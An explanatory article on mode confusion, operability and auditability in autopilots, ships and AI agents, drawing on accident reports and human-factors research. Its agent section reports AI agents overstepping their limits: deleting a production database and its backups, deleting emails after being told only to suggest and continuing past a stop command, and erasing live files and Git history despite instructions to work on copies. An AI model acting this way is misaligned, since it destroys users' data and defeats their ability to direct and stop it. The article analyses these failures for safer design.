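# Understandable Modes and Auditable Actions in Autonomous Systems and AI Agents

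## What modes, operability and auditability mean

A mode is a state of a system that determines how it behaves, including how it responds to a given input. Autopilots, chemical plants, cars and, more recently, AI agents all have modes. The operator, the person who directs or supervises such a system while it works, has to know which mode is active. Operability is how well an operator can understand, direct and stop a system in use. A system is auditable if it produces and keeps enough trustworthy evidence for someone to reconstruct its actions afterwards, check them against rules and assign responsibility.

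An airline accident in France shows both needs. On 20 January 1992, an Air Inter Airbus A320 crashed near Mont Sainte-Odile while descending towards Strasbourg. The aircraft was flying in a "selected" autopilot mode, in which the pilots set the target values themselves. According to the Commission of Investigation's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993), the aircraft's vertical speed settled at 3,300 feet per minute, while the published approach called for about 800.

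The A320's autopilot could take a descent command as an angle or as a vertical speed. The digits "-33" could therefore mean either a path 3.3 degrees below the horizontal or a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. The vertical speed on a 3.3-degree path depends on ground speed (vertical speed = ground speed × the tangent of the angle). At 140 knots, it is a little over 800 feet per minute. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's case history *Airbus A320-111*, conversation on the cockpit voice recorder indicates that the crew intended the 3.3-degree path. They may have selected the vertical speed mode by mistake, but investigators never established this conclusively.

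The pilots needed to know which mode was active during the descent, and the investigators later needed to know how the aircraft had come to be in it, which they could only partly establish. The Commission kept several theories open, including an unintentional command by a crew with incorrect knowledge of the autopilot's vertical mode. It also kept open, though it considered this very improbable, a fault in the panel where pilots enter their targets, either a defective mode button or a corrupted value. The investigators could not decide between the theories from voices and a flight path alone. The Commission did find that, under every theory, the crew had not perceived the discrepancy, although the aircraft was descending at four times the reference rate, with its nose abnormally low and its speed rising.

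### Modes and attention

The Air Inter case is an unusually clear example of a mode, because the same digits had two meanings, depending only on the autopilot's state. The Commission recommended that Airbus change the panel to show the target unambiguously, in the units in use, and repeat it on the primary flight display, the main instrument screen in front of each pilot.

Whether such a display is enough depends on where the pilot is looking. The interface designer Jef Raskin made attention part of his definition of a modal interface, which DePaul University's teaching page *Modes* reproduces. An interface is modal with respect to a given gesture when its current state "is not the user's locus of attention" and it will respond to the gesture in one of several ways depending on that state. Caps Lock is a familiar example. A typist who has just pressed the key knows what the next letter will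 look like, so the keyboard is not yet modal in Raskin's sense. Ten minutes later, when the typist is thinking about a password, it is modal. Shift changes the letters in the same way but causes far less trouble, because the typist has to hold it down and so keeps the state in mind. Raskin called a state held this way a quasimode.

A mode is a property of the machine, but modality in Raskin's sense also depends on the user's attention. A warning light or a line of text on a panel removes the problem only for an operator who attends to it. The definition is therefore hard to use as an engineering specification, since a design can't show where a user's attention will be, but it explains why adding indicators so often helps less than expected.

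His definition also starts from a gesture, but automated systems go on acting when nobody touches them. *Flight-Deck Automation* (Wiener and Curry, 1980) describes an Eastern Airlines L-1011 approaching Miami on a clear night in December 1972. A landing-gear light would not come on, and the crew became absorbed in removing the bulb and trying to put it back. They did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged, and the aircraft spiralled slowly into the ground. The cockpit voice recorder picked up an altitude alert chiming before the crash. The crew's error was mode confusion, in which an operator believes the system is in one mode when it is in another. It arose from a change of state that the crew missed, not from an ambiguous command.

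### The supervisor's two models

Both crews were practicing supervisory control, in which a person sets goals and monitors while a machine carries out the control actions. The supervisor may leave a process running and adjust it occasionally, or may give one instruction at a time and wait for the result. In 1980, Wiener and Curry already treated the argument for supervisory control as familiar: machines are very good at moment-to-moment control, and people are flexible enough to take over when something unforeseen happens. They also gave the equally familiar objection that people are poor monitors and will probably miss critical signals.

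Anyone who controls a process needs a model of how it behaves and what state it is in. Even a thermostat has a crude one built into its logic. Rodriguez, Zimmerman and colleagues write in *Identifying Mode Confusion Potential in Software Design* that a person who controls the process through automation also needs a model of the automation. Their diagram of the control loop places both models inside the human supervisor. Sensors pass information from the process to the automated controller, which acts on the process through actuators. The supervisor sees much of this only through displays.

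The Air Inter pilots' model of the process covered the aircraft's height, speed and rate of descent, and the ground ahead. Their model of the automation covered what the autopilot would do with "-33". If they had the autopilot's mode wrong, as the leading theory has it, they also expected the wrong flight path, and would keep expecting it until they corrected it from an instrument. Human-factors researchers use the term "mental model" for what an operator believes about a system's state and behaviour. Rodriguez and colleagues give two reasons a mental model can be wrong: it was incorrect or incomplete from the start, or faulty feedback failed to keep it up to date. Where several people and several automated controllers share a task, all their models have to agree.

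Operators tend to discover that they have misunderstood the automation from the behaviour of the process it controls. Woods and Sarter (1998), in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, concluded from simulator studies, surveys and incident data that crews generally notice their misunderstanding when the aircraft does something odd, such as flying past the point where it should have begun to descend, and not from displays of what the automation is doing. By then there may not be much time left to recover. Such an event is called an automation surprise, a term that covers any behaviour the operator did not expect, whether or not mode confusion caused it.

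### Five questions

Rodriguez and colleagues list five questions, credited to Wiener and Curry, that pilots commonly ask when they have lost track of their automation. The questions divide fairly well into those an operator needs answered only while the system runs and those someone will ask again later.

| The pilot's question | What answers it during operation | Does it also need a record? |
|---|---|---|
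| What is the computer doing? | A display of the current mode and action | Yes: the display changes as soon as the state does |
| Why is it doing that? | The command or condition that set the action off | Yes: the cause lies in the past |
| What will it do next? | A preview of the next step or mode change | No: the answer is useful only beforehand |
| How do I stop it from doing that? | A control that works in the current mode | No, unless the stop fails and someone investigates |
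| How do I get it to do what I want? | Controls that work as the operator expects | No, unless people later dispute what the operator asked for |

All five questions concern operability. The questions about what and why also concern auditability, and an investigator asks them in the past tense. A record can also be needed before anything has gone wrong. Woods and Sarter's version of the list, which they trace to later work by Wiener, includes "How did I get into this mode?" A pilot can't answer that from a panel that shows only the present state, however clear it is, and needs at least a short history of mode changes and what triggered them.

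### Operability in the standards

*Systems and software engineering* (ISO/IEC 25010, 2023) defines operability as a product having functions and attributes that make it "easy to operate and control". A note relates the term to controllability, robustness against user error and conformity with user expectations. This edition places operability under interaction capability, a broader category that was previously called "usability". ISO/IEC now use "usability" for whether particular users in a particular setting achieve their tasks effectively, efficiently and with satisfaction, whereas operability is a property of the product itself.

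Read narrowly, that definition covers questions about stopping and directing a system better than questions about what the system is doing. The standard covers much of the latter under a related quality, self-descriptiveness. The reference page *Interaction Capability* explains it as presenting appropriate information, where the user needs it, so that a product's capabilities and use are immediately obvious. Keeping the two qualities separate is harmless for software that a person works directly. But someone supervising automation cannot choose the right control without knowing the current mode, so operability needs a wider sense that includes understanding the system as well as directing and stopping it.

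### Auditability, auditing and accountability

*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between accountability, auditability and auditing, which people often use interchangeably, in a way that also works for older systems. Accountability is the goal, and means that an auditor can determine whether a system complied with policy and assign responsibility for violations. Auditability is the property that makes this possible, because the system produces, preserves and exposes enough trustworthy evidence. Auditing is the process of reconstructing behaviour from that evidence, checking it against policy and assigning responsibility.

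Nian and colleagues give the example of a company's AI system that reads customer records, queries an outside service, drafts an email and sends it on behalf of an employee. The next day, the recipient reports that the email disclosed information it should not have. The company now has to find out what happened, whether the system complied with policy, and who or what was responsible. It can start an audit at once, but whether the audit can answer these questions depends on what the system recorded the day before. Nian and colleagues break auditability down into five conditions, from the recoverability of single actions to the integrity of the record, and argue that a defensible verdict requires all five.

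The standards also use "accountability" in a narrower sense. arc42, a site that collects definitions of software qualities, quotes the 25010 definition of accountability as a product's capability to let people trace an entity's actions uniquely to that entity. ISO/IEC (2022) includes both meanings in one entry, which says that accountability relates to an allocated responsibility but, for systems, is this kind of traceability. The difference matters when software acts with a person's login. A log may conclusively tie a deletion to one account without showing whether the account's owner, the software or the company that configured it should answer for the deletion. Traceability is therefore evidence for accountability in the fuller sense, but not enough to establish it.

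### From autopilots to AI agents

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a user's goal over several steps by using software tools. Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program that produces text. Some of that text consists of requests to use tools, and the model receives the results as input for its next step.

A tool call is a single request to run a command, read or change data, or use an outside service. Tool calls are an agent's closest equivalent to movements of the controls. Nian and colleagues say an audit has to recover actions including tool calls, file operations, database queries, approvals and task handoffs. They do not ask for a record of every internal state of the model.

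The harness is the software around the model that passes it context, runs its tool calls and applies permissions. The model and the harness often come from different companies. Jacobs's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* describes a case from April 2026 in which the harness was Cursor, a programming tool, and the model was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. A single call to the cloud provider Railway took nine seconds to erase the production database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, and its recent backups. The firm's founder, Jer Crane, blamed the surrounding systems more than the model, since Railway's interface allowed the deletion without confirmation.

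A permission mode is a setting that determines which tool calls an agent may make without asking, which need approval and which are blocked. It is a mode in the full sense because the same request to delete a file leads to a deletion under one setting, a question to the operator under another and a refusal under a third.

The supervisor of an agent therefore still needs two mental models, one of the process and one of the automation. The process is now an inbox, a database or a folder of files, and the automation is the harness together with the AI model inside it. Rodriguez and colleagues could draw the descent logic of a flight management system as a diagram of states and transitions, and compare it with what a pilot's guide would lead a pilot to expect. An agent's permission modes can be diagrammed and checked in a similar way, but its tasks cannot, because they are open-ended. The operator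 names a goal and the agent works out the steps, some of which neither its designers nor its operator had thought of. The difference from earlier automation is only one of degree, since Rodriguez and colleagues remark that even designers often do not completely understand the automation they build. Woods and Sarter had already quoted a joke definition in 1998 of an agent as a program with an interface so obscure that the user has to think of it as a quirky but powerful person.

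A larger difference is that people instruct agents in ordinary language. A pilot's "-33" had only two possible readings, and a panel of buttons determined which one applied, whereas a sentence typed to an agent has no fixed set of readings. The instruction may also be lost while the agent is working. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs AI alignment work at Meta, asked the agent OpenClaw to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she said so. Simon Willison, a programmer, reproduced her account on his weblog. The method had worked on a small test inbox, but her real one was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the harness condenses earlier material to fit the limited amount of text a model can take in. On Yue's account, her instruction was lost during compaction, and the agent began deleting emails. At 6:00 pm she asked it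 to describe what it was doing, and three minutes later she wrote "STOP OPENCLAW" while the commands continued.

Yue had treated her sentence as though it set a mode in which the agent could only make suggestions. As far as her account goes, it was only text in the model's context, with nothing in the harness to enforce it and no indicator to show when it had disappeared. Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI alignment director* reports that she ended the run by going to the computer and killing the processes.

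Unlike an A320 pilot, she could also ask the machine in English what it had done. IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'* quotes part of the reply: "I violated it. You're right to be upset." This reads like an answer to the pilots' "why", but the model composed it after the event, so an investigator would still need to check it against the record of commands.

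Pilots also get formal training that people who install an agent usually don't. Pilots moving to a new type of aircraft go through transition training, with recurrent training later. Even so, training managers told Woods and Sarter that crews learned only a set of basic modes in class and picked up the rest in regular service. Yue's case suggests that professional knowledge of AI is a poor substitute for knowing how a particular product behaves when its context fills up.

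Agents can also damage the records people would use to reconstruct their actions. An autopilot has no command that erases the flight recorder, but a coding agent often works on the same disk that holds a project's history. TechRadar's *'I broke something'* describes a case that a developer reported in a Reddit post, which has since disappeared. The developer had told the agent, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, to work on copies and leave the original files alone. While clearing out a test folder, the agent followed 614 links back to the live files and deleted 48,218 of those files in under two minutes. It also destroyed the contents and history stored in Git, the system that tracks versions of the files. Git could still list thousands of file names but could no longer restore the files' contents.

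## How operators lose track of what mode a system is in

The Air Inter crew probably gave a command whose meaning they had misread, and the Eastern crew failed to notice that their autopilot had disengaged. Rodriguez and colleagues, including Nancy Leveson, a software-safety researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, sort failures like these by six design features behind them: ambiguous interfaces, inconsistent behaviour, indirect mode changes, lack of appropriate feedback, limits on the operator's authority, and unintended side effects. Because these are properties of a design, an engineer can look for them before anyone flies the aircraft. They also overlap, and a single accident often involves several.

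### What airline pilots know about their automation

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, reported three studies of how trained people cope with such features in the Boeing 737-300's flight management system, the computer that flies the aircraft along a programmed route and vertical profile. Pilots can program a whole flight on a keyboard unit with many pages of data, or dial in single targets, such as a heading or an altitude, on a separate mode panel. The mode determines which targets the aircraft follows.

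They first sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots at one airline, asking when the system had surprised them and which modes they did not understand. The 135 who replied had an average of 944 hours on the aircraft. They reported 54 cases of trouble with data entry, 38 involving the logic of automatic descents and 28 involving mode changes that the pilots had not commanded. The reports show what surprises working pilots, but not how often surprises happen, because only 15% replied and pilots with a story to tell may have been more likely to do so.

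Sarter and Woods also watched ten crews across 15 simulator sessions as they converted to the aircraft. With few exceptions, the crews had trouble with the basics only in the early sessions. Later, their errors and questions concerned how the modes fitted together, and they had much the same problems as the pilots in the survey.

In the experiment, 20 volunteer pilots each flew a one-hour simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen already flew the aircraft for the airline, and six were finishing their conversion training. An instructor acted as co-pilot and air traffic controller, and the flight included events chosen to expose gaps in the pilots' knowledge. Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route or flying a holding pattern. More than 14 fell short on each of seven other tasks, which mostly involved an unusual situation or a question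 about what the system would do next.

In one of these tasks, an aborted take-off, the instructor asked each pilot just before departure how they would abandon the take-off at 40 knots with the automatic throttles on. Below 64 knots, these throttles keep moving towards take-off power, so if a pilot pulls the levers back without disconnecting the system, they will move forward again. Sixteen of the 20 pilots did not mention disconnecting it, although three of them corrected themselves when asked directly. At least ten of the 16 flew the aircraft regularly, since only six of the 20 were still in training.

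Two pilots said they would have held the levers back by hand. Sarter and Woods doubted this, because a pilot who doesn't expect the levers to move has no reason to hold them. The pilots only described what they would do, so the result measures their knowledge rather than their behaviour on a runway.

### Ambiguous and inconsistent interfaces

An interface is ambiguous when one input or indication has several meanings, as "-33" did in the A320. Sarter and Woods pointed out that the two kinds of descent target are hard to confuse when spoken, as in "two thousand five hundred feet" and "two-point-five degrees". The targets look almost the same on the display, so the pilot has to read a separate mode indication every time to know what the number means. Showing the units, as the French investigators recommended, would make the value itself look different in each mode.

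Inconsistent behaviour also misleads operators, because what they learn in one situation can be wrong in a similar one. Rodriguez and colleagues found an example in a descent system they modelled as a case study. They based it on the pilot's guide to the McDonnell Douglas MD-11 but invented much of the detail, and they warn that nothing in the study applies to the real aircraft's automation. When the aircraft is more than five knots too fast, an "ADD DRAG" message appears and the pilot has to extend the speed brakes. When it is more than five knots too slow, a "REDUCE DRAG" message appears, but the pilot doesn't have to do anything. If the speed falls to ten knots below the target, the system adds thrust by itself.

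Only "ADD DRAG" requires the pilot to act, though both messages look like instructions. A consistent design would use the imperative only when action is needed and word the other message as a report. Rodriguez and colleagues found the problem by noticing a lack of symmetry in their diagram of the pilot's tasks, a check that takes little effort.

An airline can also create inconsistency by running several versions of the same software. During Sarter and Woods's survey, three slightly different versions of the flight management software were in use, and they required different formats for some entries. Pilots typed in an altitude restriction as they had on another aircraft and got an "Invalid Entry" message that did not help them find the right format. This often happened under time pressure, and in some cases it contributed to an aircraft violating its altitude clearance. Keeping entry formats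 the same across versions would prevent these mistakes, and a message that gave the expected format would at least help pilots correct them faster.

### Changes that nobody commanded or noticed

The fictional descent system also has an indirect mode change, one that the operator did not explicitly command. Aircraft have to slow down below a certain altitude, and in US airspace the usual limit is 250 knots below 10,000 feet. The system is following a programmed path down, in a mode called Descent Path, and the aircraft is picking up speed. If the aircraft is still above the speed limit when it is 750 feet above the speed-limit altitude (10,750 feet in the US example), the system switches to another mode, Descent Path Overspeed. It displays a speed-limit message on the keyboard unit, makes the speed-limit altitude its new target and stops the descent. Once the speed has dropped to three knots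 below the limit, the system clears the message and starts down again.

The mode annunciator does not change during this sequence. This display, usually a row of short labels in front of each pilot, names the modes in use. The pilot sees a message come and go on a different screen and has to infer that the aircraft has left one mode for another and then returned. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore count the case as an example of both missing feedback and an indirect mode change.

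Rodriguez and colleagues suggest adding two alerts, "Stop Descent" and "Begin Descent". These would leave the indirect mode change in place but might make confusion less likely, a judgement they leave to human-factors experts. A designer could go further and require the pilot's agreement before the aircraft levels off, but a pilot who was looking elsewhere would break the speed limit. Indirect mode changes often exist to protect the aircraft, so designers can't simply ban them.

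Pilots had reported the same problem in the survey, where most of the 28 reports of uncommanded changes described the 737 leaving its vertical speed mode. If a pilot asks for a climb or descent too steep for the speed to stay within range, the system switches to a mode that protects the speed, and the rate of climb or descent may change dramatically. When the experimenters asked what would happen if a pilot demanded an excessive climb, all six pilots in conversion training and five of the 14 experienced pilots answered incorrectly.

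An operator who has lost track of the mode may not notice straight away. *Safety-Relevant Mode Confusions* (Bredereke and Lankenau, 2004) illustrates the delay with a toy machine that has four modes and a user whose mental model has only three. At the second input, the machine enters the mode that the user doesn't know about. Its next output is still what the user expects, and it does nothing surprising until the fourth input. By then the cause is two steps back, and the user is likely to look for it in the wrong place.

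Missing feedback can also mislead operators when the mode hasn't changed. In their experiment, Sarter and Woods cut the radio signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway while pilots were following it at about 3,000 feet. The guidance symbols vanished from the display. Observers had the impression that some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking straight at the display. Sarter and Woods concluded that the absence of a symbol is a poor way to announce a fault. The remedy is to show something new on the display when a function stops working.

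A much longer delay caused the cruise ship Royal Majesty to run aground on a shoal east of Nantucket Island on 10 June 1995, while it was sailing from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997) that the ship was about 17 miles from where its officers thought it was. Nobody died, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million.

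The cable to the antenna of the ship's satellite navigation receiver had come apart soon after departure. Without a signal, the receiver switched automatically to dead reckoning, estimating the ship's position from its last known position, heading and speed. These estimates did not account for the wind and currents that push a ship sideways. The receiver marked the change with a brief chirp and the small letters "DR" on its own screen. The autopilot steered by the estimates for well over a day as though they were satellite fixes, and the officers plotted the ship's position from the same receiver.

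The receiver did give feedback, but only on its own screen, and the autopilot and the chart used its positions without any indication of their quality. If a reading depends on a mode, every display and machine that uses the reading has to receive the mode too. An independent check would also have exposed the error, and the NTSB put much of the blame on people. Its *Safety Recommendation* (1997) to the cruise line lists the officers' overreliance on the bridge system's automated features first in the probable cause.

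### Limits on the operator's authority

Some systems block an operator's action, or allow it and then undo it. On 26 April 1994, a China Airlines Airbus A300-600R crashed while landing at Nagoya, Japan. Seven of the 271 people on board survived, according to an August letter from the NTSB (1994).

The FAA's *Airbus 300B4-622R* describes an approach that a co-pilot was flying by hand. While descending through 1,000 feet, he accidentally triggered the go-around lever on the throttles, which pilots use to abandon a landing. Thrust increased, the aircraft rose above its approach path, and the co-pilot pushed the control column forward to get back down. The crew then engaged the autopilot, which was still in go-around mode and so commanded a climb. The column moved only the elevators, the hinged surfaces at the back of the tailplane, but the autopilot could tilt the whole tailplane, and it did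 so towards the nose-up limit to counteract the co-pilot's push. The aircraft eventually pitched up steeply, lost speed and stalled.

Nagoya was only partly a case of mode confusion. The captain had noticed the lever and told the co-pilot to disengage it, so the crew had at least a partial idea of the mode. They seem not to have understood how to get out of it, or that the autopilot was countering the co-pilot's push on the column. FlightGlobal reported that the crew tried to override the autopilot manually and did not disengage the mode. Pushing the column is a natural way to make an aircraft descend, and in many autopilot modes it would have been harmless.

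The design remedy is to have the autopilot disconnect when a pilot pushes hard on the controls. Airbus had already announced a change to the flight control computers, but had classed it as recommended rather than mandatory. China Airlines judged that the change was not urgent and planned to make it when the computers next needed repair. Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission faulted both the design of the flight control system and the airline's training of its crews in its *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996).

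Removing every limit on the operator would create other dangers, since some limits stop a confused pilot from stalling or overstressing the aircraft. Designers could instead make sure that whatever an operator instinctively tries in an emergency either works or immediately produces an explanation of why it didn't. The aircraft in Sarter and Woods's experiment fell far short of this. They asked 20 pilots how to leave the automatic approach mode if a controller ordered them to turn away from other traffic. Only three knew all three ways, and seven knew none. Six believed that pressing the approach button again would work, as it does with many ordinary switches, but here it had no effect. One pilot in the survey described a crew who tried two other modes in this situation, failed, and turned off all the automatic flight systems.

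### Actions with side effects

An action can also do what the operator intended but have an unintended side effect. Bredereke and Lankenau describe an MD-88 airliner whose captain set the autopilot to level off at 5,000 feet. An adjustment to the vertical speed disarmed the level-off without his knowledge, and the aircraft climbed dangerously past that altitude.

Such effects are hard to learn because they may depend on timing. Sarter and Woods discuss the crash of another A320, at Bangalore in 1990. Selecting a lower altitude normally just gave the autopilot a new target. But if the aircraft was already within 200 feet of the old target, the same selection put it into Open Descent, a mode in which the engines idle and the aircraft maintains its speed by descending. On their account, the pilot probably did not know he was within 200 feet, so he did not expect a mode change or look for one.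 Ten seconds before impact, the crew discovered what had happened, but that was too late for the engines to recover from idle.

On 6 July 2013 Asiana flight 214, a Boeing 777, struck a seawall short of the runway at San Francisco, and three of the 291 passengers died. The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall* (2014) traces the loss of speed to a sequence of mode changes. The aircraft was too high, and the pilot flying it selected a mode called flight level change to descend faster. The altitude set on the mode panel was the one to use if the landing was abandoned, which was higher than the aircraft, so the autopilot started to climb. The pilot disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which unexpectedly left the aircraft without automatic speed control.

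Pulling the levers back stopped the climb, but in that mode it also put the automatic throttle into a state labelled HOLD. The throttle then left the levers where they were and did not control the speed. The Flight Safety Foundation notes that the levers were at idle and that the crew did not recognise how quickly they were losing speed. By the time they decided to climb away, the aircraft could no longer do so. The NTSB listed the pilot's unintended deactivation of automatic speed control among the probable causes.

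The most thorough remedy is to separate the functions, so that moving a lever by hand never switches off a protection. If engineering reasons rule that out, the system can announce the side effect when the action occurs. Sarter and Woods considered a broader scheme in which every human and machine on the flight deck would have to agree to an input before it took effect. They thought it would help people keep track but would be counterproductive if applied to every input, because automation is supposed to reduce work. A designer could require agreement only for actions that cancel a protection or an armed level-off, which are few enough for a crew to take seriously.

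### Mode annunciators and displays that look ahead

The mode annunciator is the standard remedy for mode confusion in most cockpits. On the 737-300, it is part of the attitude display, which shows whether the aircraft is level. It has separate labels for the automatic throttles, the pitch and roll modes, and the autopilot's status. Some labels show armed modes, which will take effect when a condition is met, such as reaching an altitude, so the annunciator also gives pilots a little information about what the automation will do next.

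A mode display can still fail in several ways. Some modes never appear on it. Rodriguez and colleagues found several of these in their case study, and they add that pilots should have to know only the modes they need to supervise, not every internal one. A label also gives only the mode's name, so the pilot has to remember what the mode does. The Asiana crew's displays showed HOLD, but none of the crew noticed the change. Even a pilot who had read it would have needed to know that "hold" in this case meant the throttles would let the speed fall.

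Sarter and Woods argued that pilots check annunciators when they expect a change rather than watching them continuously, so they may miss unexpected changes. They asked the 20 pilots in their study which throttle labels would appear during the take-off run. Five named both of the important ones, 12 named one, and three could not name any. Only five knew the height at which the go-around mode becomes available during a landing.

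Aircraft, cars and robots have similar mode displays with similar weaknesses. *Mode Awareness Interfaces in Automated Vehicles, Robotics, and Aviation* (Dönmez Özkan, Mirnig and colleagues, 2021) narrowed 1,051 search results to 103 papers for analysis, of which 45 concerned aviation, 42 automated driving and 16 robots. Most of the interfaces showed the mode as words on a screen, often with icons, and the wording varied between systems. Many papers described the existing indicators as too simple for what the automation could do. One reported that modern aircraft had as many as 20 operating modes but still indicated them much as they did when an autopilot could only hold a height or a heading.

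Operators already have a lot to look at, so adding more visual indicators is not an easy solution. Dönmez Özkan and colleagues found that using other senses helped only partly. Sounds are less effective in a noisy cockpit, and one study reported that pilots generally rejected them as a main channel. Vibration works but quickly becomes annoying, and vibration in a steering wheel made drivers respond worse. In cars, one study found that even a sound combined with a symbol on the instrument panel was not enough. Some papers recommended having fewer modes, as Sarter and Woods had in 1993. Sarter and Woods thought this was difficult because different customers want different functions and no single mode is efficient in every situation.

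Displays can also predict the next change, so that the operator doesn't have to work it out from the name of the current mode. In the overspeed example, such a display could warn the pilot that the aircraft will level off at a given height unless it slows down, while there is still time to use the speed brakes. NASA-funded work by Sarter and Woods had already proposed a display that showed the automation's past and predicted behaviour. They cautioned that it would have to be "intelligent", because what the automation does next depends on events that haven't happened yet.

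Dönmez Özkan and colleagues distinguish between predicting the system's own state, the user's behaviour and the surroundings. They consider the system's state the most feasible to predict because the designers know its rules, but predicting it is not enough to detect that the user expects something else. Predicting the user's behaviour requires monitoring the user, and predicting the surroundings is much easier in a storage hall than in traffic. They conclude that prediction is unlikely to replace mode indicators but could prevent enough conflicts for the indicators to stay simple.

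This conclusion is reasonable, but the evidence for it is thin. The review collected designs and reported problems but did not pool measurements of which display works best. It also excluded manuals and product specifications, so it may have missed better designs already on sale. A more basic problem is that researchers cannot directly measure whether someone knows the current mode. Eye-tracking can show that a driver looked at an indicator, but not that the driver understood it. Nearly all the studies were done in simulators or laboratories, and the reviewers found only one long-term study of everyday use, which followed Tesla drivers for six months.

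### Better training or better design

Accident investigators often recommend training, and the experiment partly supports this. Five of the six pilots in conversion training entered new targets but forgot to activate a mode that would act on them, making this mistake nine times in total. Only two of the 14 experienced pilots made it, once each. Experienced pilots were also better at choosing a mode to suit the situation. The NTSB found that Boeing's documentation and Asiana's training had described the automatic throttle and autopilot inadequately, which suggests that better instruction might have helped the Asiana crew.

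Training has limits, however. Most of the experienced pilots still left out the disconnection in the aborted take-off. Some pilots could recite how a mode worked but could not apply the knowledge in flight, which psychologists call inert knowledge. Others were unaware of the gaps in their knowledge, and one said afterwards, "I never knew that I did not know this." Pilots get by with a few familiar modes and rarely meet situations that would expose their misunderstandings. Poor displays add to the problem, because pilots can't learn from what the automation did if they can't see it. These problems are separate from the loss of skill and attention that comes with long hours of monitoring.

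Sarter and Woods recommended that pilots continue training throughout their careers, focusing on difficult situations and on how the modes fit together. They thought faulty mental models and opaque displays jointly caused pilots to lose track of modes, and that both arose because designers had not anticipated what their automation would require of its users.

John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, put more of the responsibility on design. Bredereke and Lankenau quote his view that most automation surprises in the literature come from automation whose design is "so poor that no plausible mental model can represent it accurately", rather than from one particular wrong idea held by an operator. If he is right, training can at best help pilots memorise exceptions.

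Rushby's claim fits the Bangalore crash, where the effect of turning a knob depended on an invisible 200-foot boundary, better than it fits the Royal Majesty grounding. "The receiver estimates its position when it has no signal" is a plausible mental model, and an officer who had it in mind could have caught the error by looking at the screen. His claim is also about surprises reported in the literature, which researchers may have selected because the designs were so strange. Bredereke and Lankenau cite another objection from Hourizi and Johnson, who argue that people tend to notice evidence that confirms the mode they already believe in. An operator who has stopped looking for contradictory evidence can therefore mistake the mode even when the design is clear.

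US certification rules put the first obligation on the manufacturer. Under 14 CFR 25.1302, which the Federal Aviation Administration added in 2013, a company seeking approval for an airliner design must show that qualified crews trained on the equipment can use it safely. Equipment behaviour that matters to operation must be "predictable and unambiguous", and crews must be able to intervene in a way that suits the task. Controls and information must be clear, and must show crews the effects of their actions when safety depends on it. As far as practicable, the equipment must also help crews manage errors that can reasonably be expected in service.

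Those requirements relate to all six of Leveson's features, but the rule does not forbid indirect mode changes or define when behaviour counts as predictable. It also took effect too late to apply to the original approvals of the A300-600 and the 777. Under the rule, the design must work for a trained crew, which is a sensible division of labour. Crews need training for any complex system, but a manufacturer can correct a misleading mode once for everyone, whereas an airline has to teach each new pilot about it and hope they remember it years later.

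The rule also makes Rushby's view useful in practice, because engineers can test part of it without waiting for an accident. They can write down the simplest account of a system that a trained operator could reasonably hold. They can then use model checking, a technique for searching a system's possible states by computer, to find where the system's behavior differs from that account.

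## Checking a mode design for surprises before it is used

An engineer who wants to search for surprises by computer has to describe the system and the operator's idea of it in the same form. Rushby (2002), in *Using model checking to help discover mode confusions and other automation surprises*, wrote both as finite state machines, which list the states something can be in and the rules for how each event moves it from one state to another. The engineer also writes an invariant, a condition that should be true in every state, to define when the two machines agree.

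The search program tries every possible event from the starting state, then from each new state it reaches, until it finds no new ones. If it reaches a state where the invariant is false, it prints the sequence of events that led there. The engineer can then change the design, the display or the training.

Test pilots in a simulator behave much more like real operators than a state machine does, but they can try only a small fraction of the possible situations. Rushby argued, from experience with computer hardware and communication protocols, that a complete search of a simplified model generally finds more problems than partial testing of the real system. He meant such searches to complement experiments with pilots.

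Engineers simplify the model to keep the number of states small enough to search. An aircraft can be at thousands of altitudes, but to check whether it levels off correctly, an engineer only needs to know whether it is near the chosen altitude or has reached it.

### The climb past 5,000 feet

Rushby took his example from a NASA study in which 22 airline crews flew realistic two-hour missions in DC-9 and MD-88 simulators. In five cases, the aircraft departed from its assigned altitude. Everett Palmer described one of these, the MD-88 climb mentioned earlier as an example of a side effect. During that climb, the captain's adjustment cancelled a level-off that had already begun.

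The MD-88's autopilot has a pitch mode, which determines how the aircraft climbs. In VERT SPD it climbs at a set rate, and in IAS it climbs at whatever rate keeps the airspeed constant. In ALT HLD it stays at its current altitude. Separately, the pilot can arm altitude capture, which makes the autopilot stop the climb at the altitude set on the panel. If capture is not armed, a climb in VERT SPD or IAS continues indefinitely. The autopilot enters a fourth pitch mode, ALT CAP, by itself near the chosen altitude to level off smoothly.

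The crew had levelled off at 2,100 feet after a missed approach when they were cleared to climb to 5,000. The captain set 5,000 feet on the panel, which armed the capture, and selected a climb of about 2,000 feet per minute. Passing 4,000 feet, he pressed the IAS button, which was harmless because the capture was still armed. Three seconds later, the autopilot switched to ALT CAP and disarmed the capture because the level-off had begun.

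A tenth of a second later, the captain turned the vertical speed wheel to about 4,000 feet per minute. The autopilot switched from ALT CAP to VERT SPD, and nothing was now armed to stop the climb. As the aircraft passed its assigned altitude, he said, "Five thousand. Oops, it didn't arm." He pressed the altitude hold button and switched off the automatic throttle, and the aircraft levelled off at about 5,500 feet while a voice warning sounded repeatedly.

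The captain's explanation was wrong, because the capture had armed but the autopilot had later disarmed it. The only sign of this vulnerable state was that the label "ALT" had disappeared from the part of the annunciator that shows armed modes.

### The autopilot and the pilot's belief as rules

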